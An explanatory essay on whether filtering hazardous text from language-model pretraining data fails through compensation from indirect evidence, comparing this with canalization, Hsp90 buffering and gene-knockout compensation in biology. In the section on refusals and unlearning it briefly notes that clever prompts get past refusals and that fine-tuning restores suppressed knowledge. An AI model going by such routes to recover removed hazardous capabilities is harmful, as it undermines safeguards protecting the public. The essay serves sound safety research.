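# Will removing dangerous data from pretraining fail because models learn the same things from other data?

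## What is data filtering, and what would compensation mean?

Data filtering means removing chosen documents or words from a language model's training text before training starts, usually so that the model never learns some subject. Developers have used it to remove toxic text, pornography and private data. More recently, they have used it to try to prevent hazardous capabilities, meaning knowledge or skills that could help someone cause mass harm.

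Data filtering relies on the nearly correct assumption that a model cannot know what it never read. However, language models pick up grammatical constructions that occur nowhere in their training text, and they can sometimes work out a fact that no single document states. If the same thing happens with dangerous subjects, a developer could delete every dangerous document and still end up with a dangerous model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists among the field's unsolved questions whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has let through.

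### How a model comes to know things

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This repeats over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Facts get into the weights because they help the model predict text that mentions them.

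*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) continued the pretraining of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented things, such as a fortieth government of Mars. After each encounter with a passage, the model gave more probability to the right words, then lost part of the gain over the following steps. When a passage appeared ten times, once every hundred steps, the gains accumulated. They were largest for sentences the model had seen word for word, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for statements that combined information from several sentences. This could explain why models know little about rarely mentioned things, since they would lose each gain before the next mention. But *LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts back to the training text that mentions them, reports that a model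 kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining, and that how often a fact appeared did not by itself determine whether the model learned or forgot it.

This is mildly encouraging for filtering, because a filter may not have to catch every mention of an obscure fact if the few it misses are far enough apart. It also means that nobody can say how many leftover mentions are safe in general.

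Developers also try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it. They train models to refuse certain requests, and researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that aim to erase a subject from a finished model. Both tend to leave the knowledge recoverable. A cleverly worded prompt can get past a refusal, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, can undo either. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside teams attack them. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter in private and which no developer can recall. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, argues for filtering in its post *Deep Ignorance* on the grounds that a model ignorant of the subject is unlikely to be much help even if all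 its refusals are removed.

*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models. But practice lags behind. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, describes filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves detectors for specific harms to future work.

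### Scorers, thresholds and what they miss

A filter scores each document by how likely it is to belong to the unwanted subject, then removes those that score above a threshold. The scoring can be as simple as checking for words on a list. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, began with such a list. It kept documents with fewer than two listed terms, over 90 percent of the total, without further checks. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small trained classifier then judged the rest. The classifier increased the computation needed for training by less than one percent.

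Two quantities describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the targeted text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that was in fact targeted. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about medicine, and a filter meant to remove them takes out 1,500 documents, 900 of which are about medicine. Its recall is 900/1,000, or 90 percent, and its precision is 900/1,500, or 60 percent. The filter has missed 100 medical documents and removed 600 non-medical ones. Lowering the threshold for removal would catch some of the missed documents but also remove more non-medical ones.

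Which error matters more depends on the purpose. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter. Their stricter version used only the word list and discarded 8.42 percent of pretraining documents, many of them harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this trade-off by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a long memoir contains one medical sentence, their method can remove that sentence and keep the rest. When token and document filtering reduced the model's understanding of medicine equally, token filtering did less damage to its understanding of biology.

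However, a developer never knows a filter's true recall exactly, because counting what the filter missed would take a better filter. People instead report recall on a labelled sample, which may not resemble the web. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several scorers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The scorer that did best on those documents made results slightly worse when the team added it as a second stage on real pretraining data. The team suspects that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

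### What to forget, what to keep, and how to tell

Researchers use "forget domain" for the subject that the filter is meant to keep out and "retain domain" for whatever the model should still learn. The interesting retain domains are those closely related to the forget domain. Rathi and Radford, for example, aimed to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used medicine as a harmless proxy for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show any measurable dangerous ability.

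The usual test for the forget domain, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is also a proxy. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry from specialists, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge rather than the hazardous information itself, and the team removed anything sensitive before release. The conference version of the paper has 3,668 questions (another version counts 4,157). A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, while a model with a high score may still be unable to use what it knows.

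Most studies test the retain domain with MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), drawing the questions from practice exams and similar material. O'Brien and colleagues report scores for school and college biology separately from scores for the non-biology subjects, because an overall average could hide damage to biology, the subject most at risk.

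Both tests offer four answers to each question, so guessing alone scores 25 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore measured only the margin above guessing:

surviving share = (accuracy with filtering − 25) / (accuracy without filtering − 25)

The filter lowered the WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the score above chance fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points, which means about two thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Some of that remainder may not be knowledge, because the wording of WMDP's answer options sometimes gives away the right one. The score does not show where the rest came from.

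### Four sources of a surviving ability

A filtered model may still show an ability because the filter missed some of the relevant text, because the model learned the same thing from other text, because somebody trained it further, or because a search tool or document supplied the answer during use. Strictly speaking, only the second of these is compensation.

If a model still knows something after filtering, the filter may simply have missed some text, a possibility worth ruling out early. Direct evidence is training text that states or shows the very thing under test, and even small amounts can have a large effect. For example, researchers were once surprised that models trained on "English" could handle other languages. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) found that the training corpora contained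 a tiny percentage of foreign text, which still amounted to many tokens. The more text the corpora contained in a language, the better the models did at it. The apparent generalisation was at least partly ordinary learning from text that nobody had noticed.

A later paper, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), includes an audit of 5,000 lines from each of its single-language corpora, which found no line in the English corpus that was confidently in another language. Such an audit is good practice, but checking line by line can miss foreign text within a mostly English line. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, saw some of its French as quotations inside English sentences, and a language detector could well label such a line English.

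Indirect evidence is text that helps a model learn the thing being tested without containing it. The clearest cases come from grammar. In "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", for example, a model has to prefer "themselves" to "herself" even though "Victoria" is closer to the verb. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use hand-written rules to define the direct evidence for such a pattern, then look for indirect evidence among the sentences the rules do not match. Much of what they find shares part of the pattern's structure.

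The experimenter decides which evidence counts as direct and which as indirect. Some of the rules that Dai and colleagues use, including the one for the passive, match a construction only when it contains the words that appear in the test. A passive sentence with another verb stays in the corpus and counts as indirect evidence. A model that passes the test has compensated if the ability being tested is using that particular verb in the passive. But if the ability is forming passives in general, the filter left most of the direct evidence in place. Anyone who reports compensation for a hazardous subject has to make the same choice, and people agree less about where such a subject ends.

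Once the line is fixed, the definition can be exact. Let A(D) be a model's score after training on corpus D. Let S be all the direct evidence in D and I all the indirect evidence. A perfect filter leaves a score of A(D − S), and compensation is the part of it that depends on I:

compensation = A(D − S) − A(D − S − I)

A real filter removes only part of S, which we can call S′. Researchers therefore observe A(D − S′), which differs from A(D − S) because of the text the filter missed. Most studies of hazardous knowledge report only A(D) and A(D − S′), so they can't separate the effect of missed text from compensation. Measuring the last term also needs care, because removing I shrinks the corpus, which alone can lower a score. Dai and colleagues control for this by removing an equally large random group of similar sentences for comparison.

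Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) raised the worry early for facts, as opposed to grammar, in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. They also found this ability unreliable. Indirect evidence is not always enough for learning grammar either. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites an experiment with invented words in which models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

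Later training is different because it supplies the missing knowledge in new data. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens from the forget domain, the models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. The AI Security Institute found filtering in protein models "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Neither result shows that the original filter failed. But if a little fine-tuning restores a lot of the ability, pretraining probably left much of it in place, which could mean that the filter missed some text or that the model compensated.

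A model can also get information that was filtered from its training data from a document in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models on them in two ways. In the closed-book test, the models answered from what they had learned; in the open-book test, they were also given the summary. The filtered models scored near chance on the closed-book test but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. They could still read and use the text they were given, an ability no developer would want to remove.

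These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If the filter missed text on the forbidden subject, the developer needs a better scorer. A better scorer would not help against compensation, because the text responsible is not on the forbidden subject. The developer would have to widen the forget domain, and the model would lose more of what it should know. Controlling who can alter the model or connect it to a search tool is a separate problem. Published results tend not to distinguish these cases. A deliberately broad filter like O'Brien and colleagues' removes direct evidence along with much neighbouring text, so when it works, the result doesn't show whether a narrower filter would have failed through compensation.

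Biologists face a similar puzzle when they disable a gene to learn what it does. The resulting organism, called a knockout, sometimes shows no change even though the gene normally does something. The analogy with filtering is useful for suggesting causes and experiments. A second source may do the same job, in which case researchers should remove both together, or the loss may show only under harder conditions than the standard test. But the analogy cannot prove anything about models. Genomes have an evolutionary history, and a cell can respond to the loss of a gene by changing the activity of others, whereas filtering only shortens a corpus. Researchers have to train a language model without the text to find out whether it compensates.

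## Why does development reach the same result after a disturbance?

A developing organism can absorb other disturbances besides the loss of a gene. Fruit-fly larvae raised at 18°C and at 28°C grow into similar-looking flies, although chemical reactions run about twice as fast at the higher temperature, according to Stanford University's *Computational geneticists revisit a mystery in evolution*. Inherited differences often have no visible effect either. Members of a species carry many different versions of their genes, yet nearly all members develop the same organs in the same places.

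In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Waddington named this tendency canalization. *Waddington's canalization revisited* (Siegal and Bergman, 2002) quotes the observation behind it, that normal, wild-type animals vary much less in appearance than most mutant strains do. A mutation seemed both to change a trait and to weaken development's control over it.

Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys, each leading to a different end, such as an eye or an ear. If a small push sends the ball up the side of its valley, it rolls back and rejoins its path farther downhill. *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks* explains that a disturbance has a large effect only if it carries the ball over a ridge into another valley. In a 1957 book, Waddington also drew the underside of the hill as a sheet held in shape by ropes tied to pegs in the ground, which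 represent genes. Because many ropes pull on each valley, cutting one might barely change it.

Biologists can measure what this metaphor describes. *Mechanisms of gap gene expression canalization in the Drosophila blastoderm*, for example, reports canalization at the molecular level in the system that divides a fly embryo into segments. A claim of canalization has to name both the trait and the disturbance, because a trait that withstands heat may not withstand a mutation.

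### Breeding flies for their reaction to a shock

If development hides genetic differences, a strong enough disturbance should reveal them. Waddington described his best-known test of this in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953). He heated pupae of a wild fruit-fly strain from Edinburgh to 40°C for four hours, a little under a day after they had formed. About a third of the flies emerged with a broken or missing posterior crossvein, a small vein in the wing. Unheated flies of the same strain always had the vein.

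He then bred two lines and heated the pupae in every generation. In one line he bred only from flies with the defect, and by the eighteenth generation 96 percent of the heated flies had it. In the other he bred only from flies with normal wings, and the defect fell to about 7 percent by the sixteenth generation, then became more common again for reasons he could not explain.

He also raised some flies from the first line without heating them. For thirteen generations all had normal wings. In the fourteenth a few lacked the vein, and by the sixteenth 1 to 2 percent did. He bred from those few and obtained four lines in which between 67 and 95 percent of flies had the defect at an ordinary 25°C. A defect that had started as a reaction to heat had become hereditary, which Waddington called genetic assimilation.

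He explained this result conventionally, as selection on genetic differences that the original flies already had, although it looks like the inheritance of acquired characters. The differences were in many genes that affect the vein, and they had no visible effect at normal temperatures. Selection worked from the start, which is too fast for new mutations to explain.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose many genes each add a little to a fly's tendency to lose the vein, and a fly loses it when the total reaches 100. The original flies have totals from 50 to 85, so they all have the vein. Heating adds 25, so only flies that started at 75 or more lose it. Breeding from those flies gradually raises the range to, say, 70 to 105, and a few flies then lose the vein without heat.

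Genetic assimilation requires only a threshold and selection, so no new valley has to form in Waddington's landscape. *Reexamining Waddington* (Marzec and colleagues) concludes that it requires neither canalization nor new mutations. Waddington's experiments are therefore strong evidence for hidden variation, but weaker evidence for his further idea that selection had reshaped development around the new trait.

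In a related experiment, Waddington exposed fly embryos to ether vapour. Flies have a pair of small balancing organs behind their wings, and in some of the treated flies these grew to resemble a second pair of wings. According to *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*, untreated flies showed the same change after fewer than 30 generations of selection. Researchers who repeated the experiment in 1996 found that selection had favoured particular variants of *Ubx*, one of the genes that control what a body segment becomes. Waddington also tried starting from inbred lines, which have little genetic variation, but *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* quotes him as writing that these attempts "remained quite unsuccessful". They should have failed if the process depends on variation already present.

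Genome sequencing has since allowed a more direct check. In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) heated pupae and selected for extra wing veins in four inbred lines and a population made by mixing them. The mixed population assimilated the trait. Two of the inbred lines died out under the repeated heating, and a third never assimilated it. Surprisingly, the fourth did, but it had almost four times as much genetic variation as the third. A large inverted stretch of chromosome had preserved variation that inbreeding would normally have removed.

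The team also looked for new mutations caused by transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome. Few had become at all common in the selected flies, and none of those was linked to a gene whose activity had changed. However, the genetics blog Genes to Genomes describes an experiment by Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues in which new mutations did drive assimilation. Assimilation can therefore come from existing variation or new mutations, and an experimenter has to sequence the flies to tell which. Sabarís and colleagues could also breed for extra veins without heating the flies, so some of the variation had not been completely hidden.

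### Weakening one protein

Hsp90 is a protein that helps other proteins keep their working shape, including many that carry signals during development. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that some flies with only one working copy of its gene, which roughly halves the amount of Hsp90, had abnormalities in many different parts of the body. Siegal and Masel (2012), in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, stress that the abnormalities differed between strains. This suggested that each strain carried its own hidden genetic variants, which a normal supply of Hsp90 kept from having any effect, since damage from the shortage alone would be expected to cause much the same defects in every strain. After selective breeding, the new traits soon appeared even without the shortage. Rutherford and Lindquist called Hsp90 a capacitor, after the electrical component that stores charge and releases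 it later.

In 2010 Specchia and colleagues offered another explanation. They found that a shortage of Hsp90 also weakens a defence against transposons, and traced one fly's deformity to a newly inserted transposon, which is a new mutation rather than one already hidden in the strain.

Reviewers disagree about how much of the original finding this explains. *Silencing of Transposable Elements by piRNAs in Drosophila* considers new insertions the more likely cause of the abnormalities in general. The researchers who found the insertion are more cautious in *The “Special” crystal-Stellate System in Drosophila melanogaster*, where they attribute the effect to transposons "at least in part" and treat this as adding to the buffering that Rutherford and Lindquist proposed.

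Siegal and Masel think the answer depends on how much Hsp90 is lost. Transposons seem to become active only when Hsp90 falls well below half its normal level, and the 1998 experiments halved it. They also point to flies with one working copy of *piwi*, a gene in the same transposon defence. In one sensitive strain, mothers with one working copy had many more offspring with deformed eyes, but their transposons were no more active than usual. In yeast, researchers have mapped individual variants that were present before Hsp90 was impaired but have a visible effect only when it is.

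Some evidence also comes from wild flies. Chen and Wagner found a natural variant that halves Hsp90 levels. Inbreeding, which exposes harmful variants, reduced fitness faster in flies with the Hsp90 variant than in other flies, and the difference grew at higher temperatures.

The hidden-variation explanation has held up fairly well for moderate shortages of Hsp90, and a recent review, *Organismal Roles of Hsp90*, still describes the protein as a capacitor. It is less clear that Hsp90 is special. Siegal and Masel ask whether it would stand out if researchers depleted every other gene in the same way, and they mention signs from yeast that it might not.

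### Spare copies, shared work and saturating curves

Hsp90 buffers the effects of many genes at once, but a system can be robust without such a buffer. The simplest way is through redundancy. Some genes have paralogs, duplicates that may still perform similar functions, so one can compensate if the other is lost.

A system can also be robust when no part is a spare for any other. If a city closes one road, traffic spreads over many others, none of which was built to replace it. Cells can also make many of their essential molecules by more than one chemical route. The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner calls this distributed robustness. In 2000 he compared gene sequences and gene activity across the yeast genome and, according to Siegal and Bergman, concluded that interactions between unrelated genes, rather than duplicate genes, explain why yeast can lose any one of many genes without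 visible effect. When robustness is distributed, an experimenter may have no particular second gene to remove along with the first.

A system can also be robust because its output changes little when one part changes. In 1981, Henrik Kacser and James Burns set out to explain why an organism with one working and one broken copy of a gene usually looks normal. Many genes carry the instructions for enzymes, proteins that each speed up a single chemical step, and a cell makes most substances through a chain of such steps. Because the output depends on the whole chain, halving the amount of one enzyme usually reduces it only slightly.

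Take a simplified chain of ten steps that normally contribute equally to the total resistance, like ten equal resistors in a row. If a cell has a fraction x of the normal amount of one enzyme, that step's resistance rises from 1 to 1/x and the other nine stay at 1. The output, as a fraction of normal, is

output = 10 / (9 + 1/x)

| Amount of the one enzyme | Output of the chain |
|---|---|
| 200% | 105% |
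| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 0% | 0% |

With half the enzyme, the cell still produces 91 percent of the normal output, a drop that an observer could easily miss. The drop is small because the curve of output against enzyme dose is nearly flat near the normal dose. The cell has no spare gene or alternative pathway, and it does not react to the loss. The enzyme is still essential, because without it the output is zero. The drop would be larger if the other enzymes were reduced too, and halving all ten would halve the output.

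### A model in which only stability matters

Waddington argued that organisms became robust through natural selection. If one form of a trait is best, selection should favour any mechanism that keeps offspring close to that form. Siegal and Bergman built a computer model to test whether robustness can evolve without selection for one particular form.

Each simulated organism has ten genes, and the product of each gene can affect the activity of any of the ten, including its own. A table of numbers records these effects. The entry w_ij is the effect of gene j's product on gene i: positive if it activates the gene, negative if it represses it, and zero if there is no connection. Development starts from a fixed pattern of active and inactive genes and repeats one calculation:

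s_i(t + 1) = f( Σ_j w_ij s_j(t) )

Here s_i(t) is the activity of gene i at step t. The program adds up all the influences on the gene, and the function f converts the total into an activity between −1 (fully off) and +1 (fully on). In the main simulations, f is so steep that it is practically a switch. If the pattern of gene activity settles within 100 steps, it counts as the organism's phenotype (its observable traits). Otherwise, the organism leaves no offspring.

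Suppose three active genes push a fourth towards "on" with strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while another active gene pushes it towards "off" with a strength of 1.0. The total is 1.4, so the gene is fully on. If a mutation removes the strongest connection, the 1.0 one, the total rises to 2.4 and the gene stays fully on. If a mutation removes the 0.9 connection instead, the total drops to 0.5 and the gene is still fully on. But if a second mutation also removes the 0.8 connection, the total drops to −0.3 and the gene switches off completely.

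Siegal and Bergman let populations of 500 such organisms mate and mutate for 400 generations. To measure robustness, they changed one connection at random and recorded how much the final pattern changed. The organisms quickly became less sensitive to mutation under strong selection for the founder's pattern. The same happened under weaker selection and when any stable pattern was acceptable. In that last case, the patterns drifted far from the founder's, but the new patterns were harder to disturb.

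Fragile networks have more offspring that never settle into a stable state, so robustness might have evolved only because those networks were dying out. To remove this disadvantage, the researchers let each pair of parents keep producing offspring until one was stable. Robustness still evolved. After 400 generations, networks with 75 percent of the possible connections between genes were less sensitive to mutation than networks with 40 or 14 percent. In the densest networks, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73 to 95 percent.

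The model shows that networks of this kind can become robust without selection for a particular result. Siegal and Bergman argue that biologists should stop assuming such selection unless they can demonstrate it, and they apply this to Andreas Wagner's explanation of the yeast interactions. Their conclusion is narrower than Stanford University's account, which describes robustness as built into any sufficiently complex working network. The densest networks became especially robust only after many generations of selection for stability, in which the program discarded every unstable organism.

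The model has only ten genes, whereas yeast has about 6,000, of which around 500 regulate one another. Siegal and Bergman concede that it is hard to imagine a natural setting in which development has to be stable but its result doesn't matter. They reply that selection in nature may require both stability and a particular result, with the need for stability producing much of the resistance to disturbance.

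The definition of stability is another difficulty. This model belongs to a family that Andreas Wagner introduced in the 1990s. *Most Networks in Wagner's Model Are Cycling* (Pinho, Borenstein and Feldman, 2012) found that random networks in this family repeat a cycle more often than they settle on a fixed pattern. Earlier simulations had usually counted cycles as failures, although living things depend on many cycles, including the daily clock in their cells.

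A more serious objection is that this robustness may depend on the switch. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016), in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, used a version of the model in which a gene's activity can take any value from 0 to 1. When they selected genes for being fully on or off, robustness evolved easily. When they selected two of six genes for half activity, those two stayed sensitive to mutations. A typical mutation shifted their activity by about 0.08, compared with about 0.004 for the unselected genes in the same networks.

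The switch example above shows why. A gene with a total of 1.4 can lose some of its input and stay fully on, because the saturating curve is flat there. A gene that has to stay half on sits where the curve is steep, so any lost input changes its activity. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic found that the density of connections, which was important in Siegal and Bergman's work, made little difference, while the rate and size of mutations mattered a great deal. They also found that selection for stability alone produces robust networks, but they think earlier theory probably overestimated how general the effect is, since many real genes have to work at intermediate levels.

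Biologists have not settled why robust development evolved. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) lists three explanations that could all be partly true: robust organisms survive better, hidden variation helps a population adapt later, and the chemistry of gene regulation produces robust networks anyway.

### Where robustness ends

All these forms of robustness hold only within a range. For example, embryos with reduced activity of *Fgf8*, a gene that helps shape the face and skull, developed normally until activity fell below about 40 percent of its usual level. An experimenter who had stopped at 50 percent could easily have concluded that the lost activity did nothing. Someone who removes only a modest part of a language model's training data could easily conclude the same about the missing data.

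Beyond the edge, individuals also begin to differ. Suppose the dose of the enzyme in the ten-step chain varies between individuals by five percentage points either way. When the average dose is normal, doses from 95 to 105 percent give outputs from 99.5 to 100.5 percent, and everyone looks the same. If something cuts the average to 10 percent, doses from 5 to 15 percent give outputs from 34 to 64 percent. The same variation in dose now changes the output more because the curve is steeper.

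## Why do many gene knockouts show no effect?

Biologists often disable a gene to learn what it does. The observable result of losing the gene's function completely is called its null phenotype. For many genes in yeast, fish and mice, the organism still looks normal. Most of these genes must do something useful, because natural selection would not have kept a useless gene intact for long.

The number of genes that can be knocked out with no effect depends on what counts as an effect. A consortium of laboratories deleted nearly every gene in baker's yeast, one per strain. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that yeast can survive the loss of any one of about 5,000 genes, roughly 80 percent of the total, but dies if it loses any one of about 1,000 others. Many of the surviving strains don't grow normally, though. *Power provides protection*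 reports that only two fifths of deletions have no detectable effect under standard laboratory conditions.

Figures for mice vary in the same way. Minei, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Compensatory gene expression potentially rescues impaired brain development in Kit mutant mice*, cite a survey in which 1,341 of 1,751 knockouts, or 77 percent, had no harmful effect. They later put the share at two thirds and say these mice live to adulthood with no prominent defect. The original survey classed the other 410 genes as lethal, so the higher figure probably includes knockouts that survived in poor health.

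Temporarily suppressing genes can have even fewer detectable effects than deleting them. *Duplicate genes and robustness to transient gene knockouts in Caenorhabditis elegans* analysed an experiment that suppressed more than 13,000 genes of a small worm. Suppression had no detectable effect for 88.7 percent of single-copy genes and 96 percent of genes with duplicates. Some of these genes probably remained active enough to meet the cell's needs, since a cell can often manage with half the usual amount of an enzyme.

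A supposed knockout may not have disabled the gene. Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, bought 34 human cell lines, each with a mutation meant to disable one gene. They confirmed a drop in the gene's protein in 23. In eight they couldn't measure the protein reliably, and in three they could measure it but found no clear drop. Salanga and Salanga (2021), in *Genotype to Phenotype*, describe a bacterial toxin gene that still worked after a mutation that should have scrambled its protein. One team suggested that the scrambled sequence encoded a hidden protein with the same function. Another researcher found that the gene had two start signals, and the cell could use the second. Similarly, a data filter can let through some of the data it was meant to remove.

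### Paralogs that can do the same work

The most obvious explanation for a harmless knockout is that a duplicate gene, or paralog, already does the same job. Gu and colleagues (2003) tested this with growth measurements for nearly every yeast strain missing a single gene. Deletions were less often lethal when the gene had a duplicate (Weitzman, 2003), and duplicates compensated more often when they were more alike. Gu and colleagues estimated that duplicates explain at least a quarter of the deletions that have no effect.

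Such an estimate can come from a simplified calculation. Suppose a genome has 1,000 genes with duplicates and 1,000 without, and deletion is harmless for 600 of the duplicated genes and 400 of the single-copy genes. If the duplicated genes would otherwise have behaved like the single-copy ones, their duplicates account for the extra 200 harmless deletions, or 20 percent of all 1,000 harmless deletions. The calculation fails if genes with duplicates were more or less important than single-copy genes to begin with.

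*Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness* describes two studies in which duplicated mouse genes were about as likely to be essential as single-copy genes. Having a spare could still help, but the benefit could be hidden if the duplicated genes were unusually important. They might be, since Liang and Li found that the proteins these genes make tend to interact with many more other proteins.

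The yeast estimate is also compatible with Andreas Wagner's view that interactions between unrelated genes matter more than duplicates do. Wagner had reasoned that if duplicates were the main source of robustness, deleting a gene should do less harm when its duplicate was more similar. Gu and colleagues did find such a link in a much larger dataset, but the estimate still attributes only a quarter of the deletions that show no effect to duplicates.

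Removing both duplicates gives more direct evidence. Yeast without the gene *RPL6B* grows slowly, and yeast without both *RPL6B* and its close duplicate *RPL6A* dies. Biologists call it synthetic lethality when a cell can survive losing either gene but not both.

A paralog can even take over work that it does not normally do. In yeast, the protein Hst1p helps keep a group of spore-formation genes switched off. Its paralog Sir2p usually has a different job and contributes nothing at those genes in normal cells. *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness* (Hickman and Rusche, 2007) found that when Hst1p is missing, Sir2p moves to those genes and partly replaces it. An experimenter who looked only at normal cells would have had no reason to suspect that Sir2p could do this.

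### Paralogs that become more active

Sir2p changes where it works, but other paralogs may have to become more abundant before they can replace a missing gene. Mice without *Rpl22*, which encodes part of the cell's protein-making machinery, still make proteins normally. The RPL22 protein usually represses a paralog, *Rpl22l1*, so when RPL22 is missing, *Rpl22l1* becomes more active and takes over. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) suggests checking for this kind of feedback first when a mutant looks normal. The feedback depends on the amount of protein, so temporarily suppressing the gene should trigger it too.

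Increases like this occur but are not especially common. Venkatesh and colleagues measured the paralogs of the 23 genes whose loss they had confirmed. Out of 46 pairs, 14 paralogs became more abundant and three less. However, the team had deliberately favoured pairs in which it expected compensation.

The team ran a less selective test on 930 human tumours, which often lose genes. Across 5,128 comparisons, the loss of a gene was accompanied by a rise in its paralog's protein in 12 percent of cases and a fall in 10 percent. A fall can happen when two proteins stabilise each other by binding, so that losing one makes the other less stable. The tumours had usually lost only one of their two copies of a gene, and the comparison is a correlation. Still, the paralog's protein did not rise in most cases.

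Pairs in which the paralog's level rose were more likely to be synthetic lethal, which suggests that many of the increases matter to the cell. Venkatesh and colleagues describe an earlier yeast study that found increases in just over 10 percent of 202 pairs, and only under growth conditions in which the cell needed the missing function.

### When a faulty message activates related genes

A cell makes a protein by copying the gene into messenger RNA and then reading the copy. Many knockouts put a stop signal too early in the gene. The cell still makes the messenger RNA, but recognises it as faulty and breaks it down. In zebrafish and mice, this breakdown can itself make related genes more active, which biologists call transcriptional adaptation.

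Researchers noticed it because two ways of disrupting the same gene gave different results. Besides knocking genes out, zebrafish researchers can knock them down with morpholinos, synthetic molecules that attach to a gene's messenger RNA and reduce production of its protein for a few days, leaving the gene intact. Knocking down *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels, causes severe vessel defects, but most fish with a mutated *egfl7* have no obvious defect. Rossi and colleagues found that related genes, particularly *emilin3a*, were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown embryos.

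El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, worked out much of the mechanism. They supplied four kinds of mutant fish, including the *egfl7* mutants, with normal messenger RNA for the mutated gene. The related genes stayed just as active, so a shortage of the protein had not triggered their activity. In three other mutant combinations, they disabled *upf1*, a gene that cells need to destroy faulty messenger RNA. The faulty RNA lasted longer, and the related genes no longer became more active. Injecting normal embryos with RNA that breaks down quickly was enough to activate related genes, but injecting a version protected from breakdown did not activate them.

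The response also depends on how similar a gene's sequence is to the mutated gene's. In three kinds of mouse knockout cells, at least half of the similar genes became more active, compared with at most 21 percent of other genes.

If a broken message triggers compensation, a mutant that makes no message should not compensate. When El-Brolosy and colleagues deleted the whole of *egfl7*, the fish had pronounced vessel defects, and the activity of their *emilin* genes rose less. Mutants that still made a faulty message looked normal, even though they also lacked a working *egfl7* gene. The full deletion therefore revealed a function that the smaller mutation had hidden.

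### When knockdown and knockout disagree

Some researchers instead attributed the differences between knockdowns and knockouts to side effects of the knockdown agents. According to Salanga and Salanga, Kok and colleagues made more than 20 mutant zebrafish lines for genes involved in the vessel system, and ten lacked the defects expected from earlier work. Kok and colleagues concluded that these side effects were more common than people had thought. Morpholinos, for example, can set off cell death and stress responses unrelated to their target. If that caused the original defects, the mutants look normal because the gene was never needed, so there is nothing to compensate for.

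The most useful test for separating these explanations is to give the knockdown agent to mutant fish that lack a working copy of its target gene. The agent should do nothing to these fish if it causes harm only by blocking that gene, but it should harm them too if it is toxic for some other reason.

| Experiment | Expected if the mutant compensates | Expected if the agent has side effects |
|---|---|---|
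| Give the agent to mutants | No defect | The usual defect |
| Give normal embryos a slightly altered agent that cannot bind the target | No defect | A defect, if the toxicity is general |
| Replace the missing product in knockdown embryos | The defect shrinks | The defect remains |
| Suppress the suspected compensating gene in mutants | The defect appears | Mutants still look normal |
| Stop mutants from breaking down the faulty message | The defect appears, if breakdown is the trigger | Mutants still look normal |

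An experimenter who suppresses the compensating gene in mutant fish should also suppress it, as a control, in fish without the original mutation, because the gene may be important in normal fish too.

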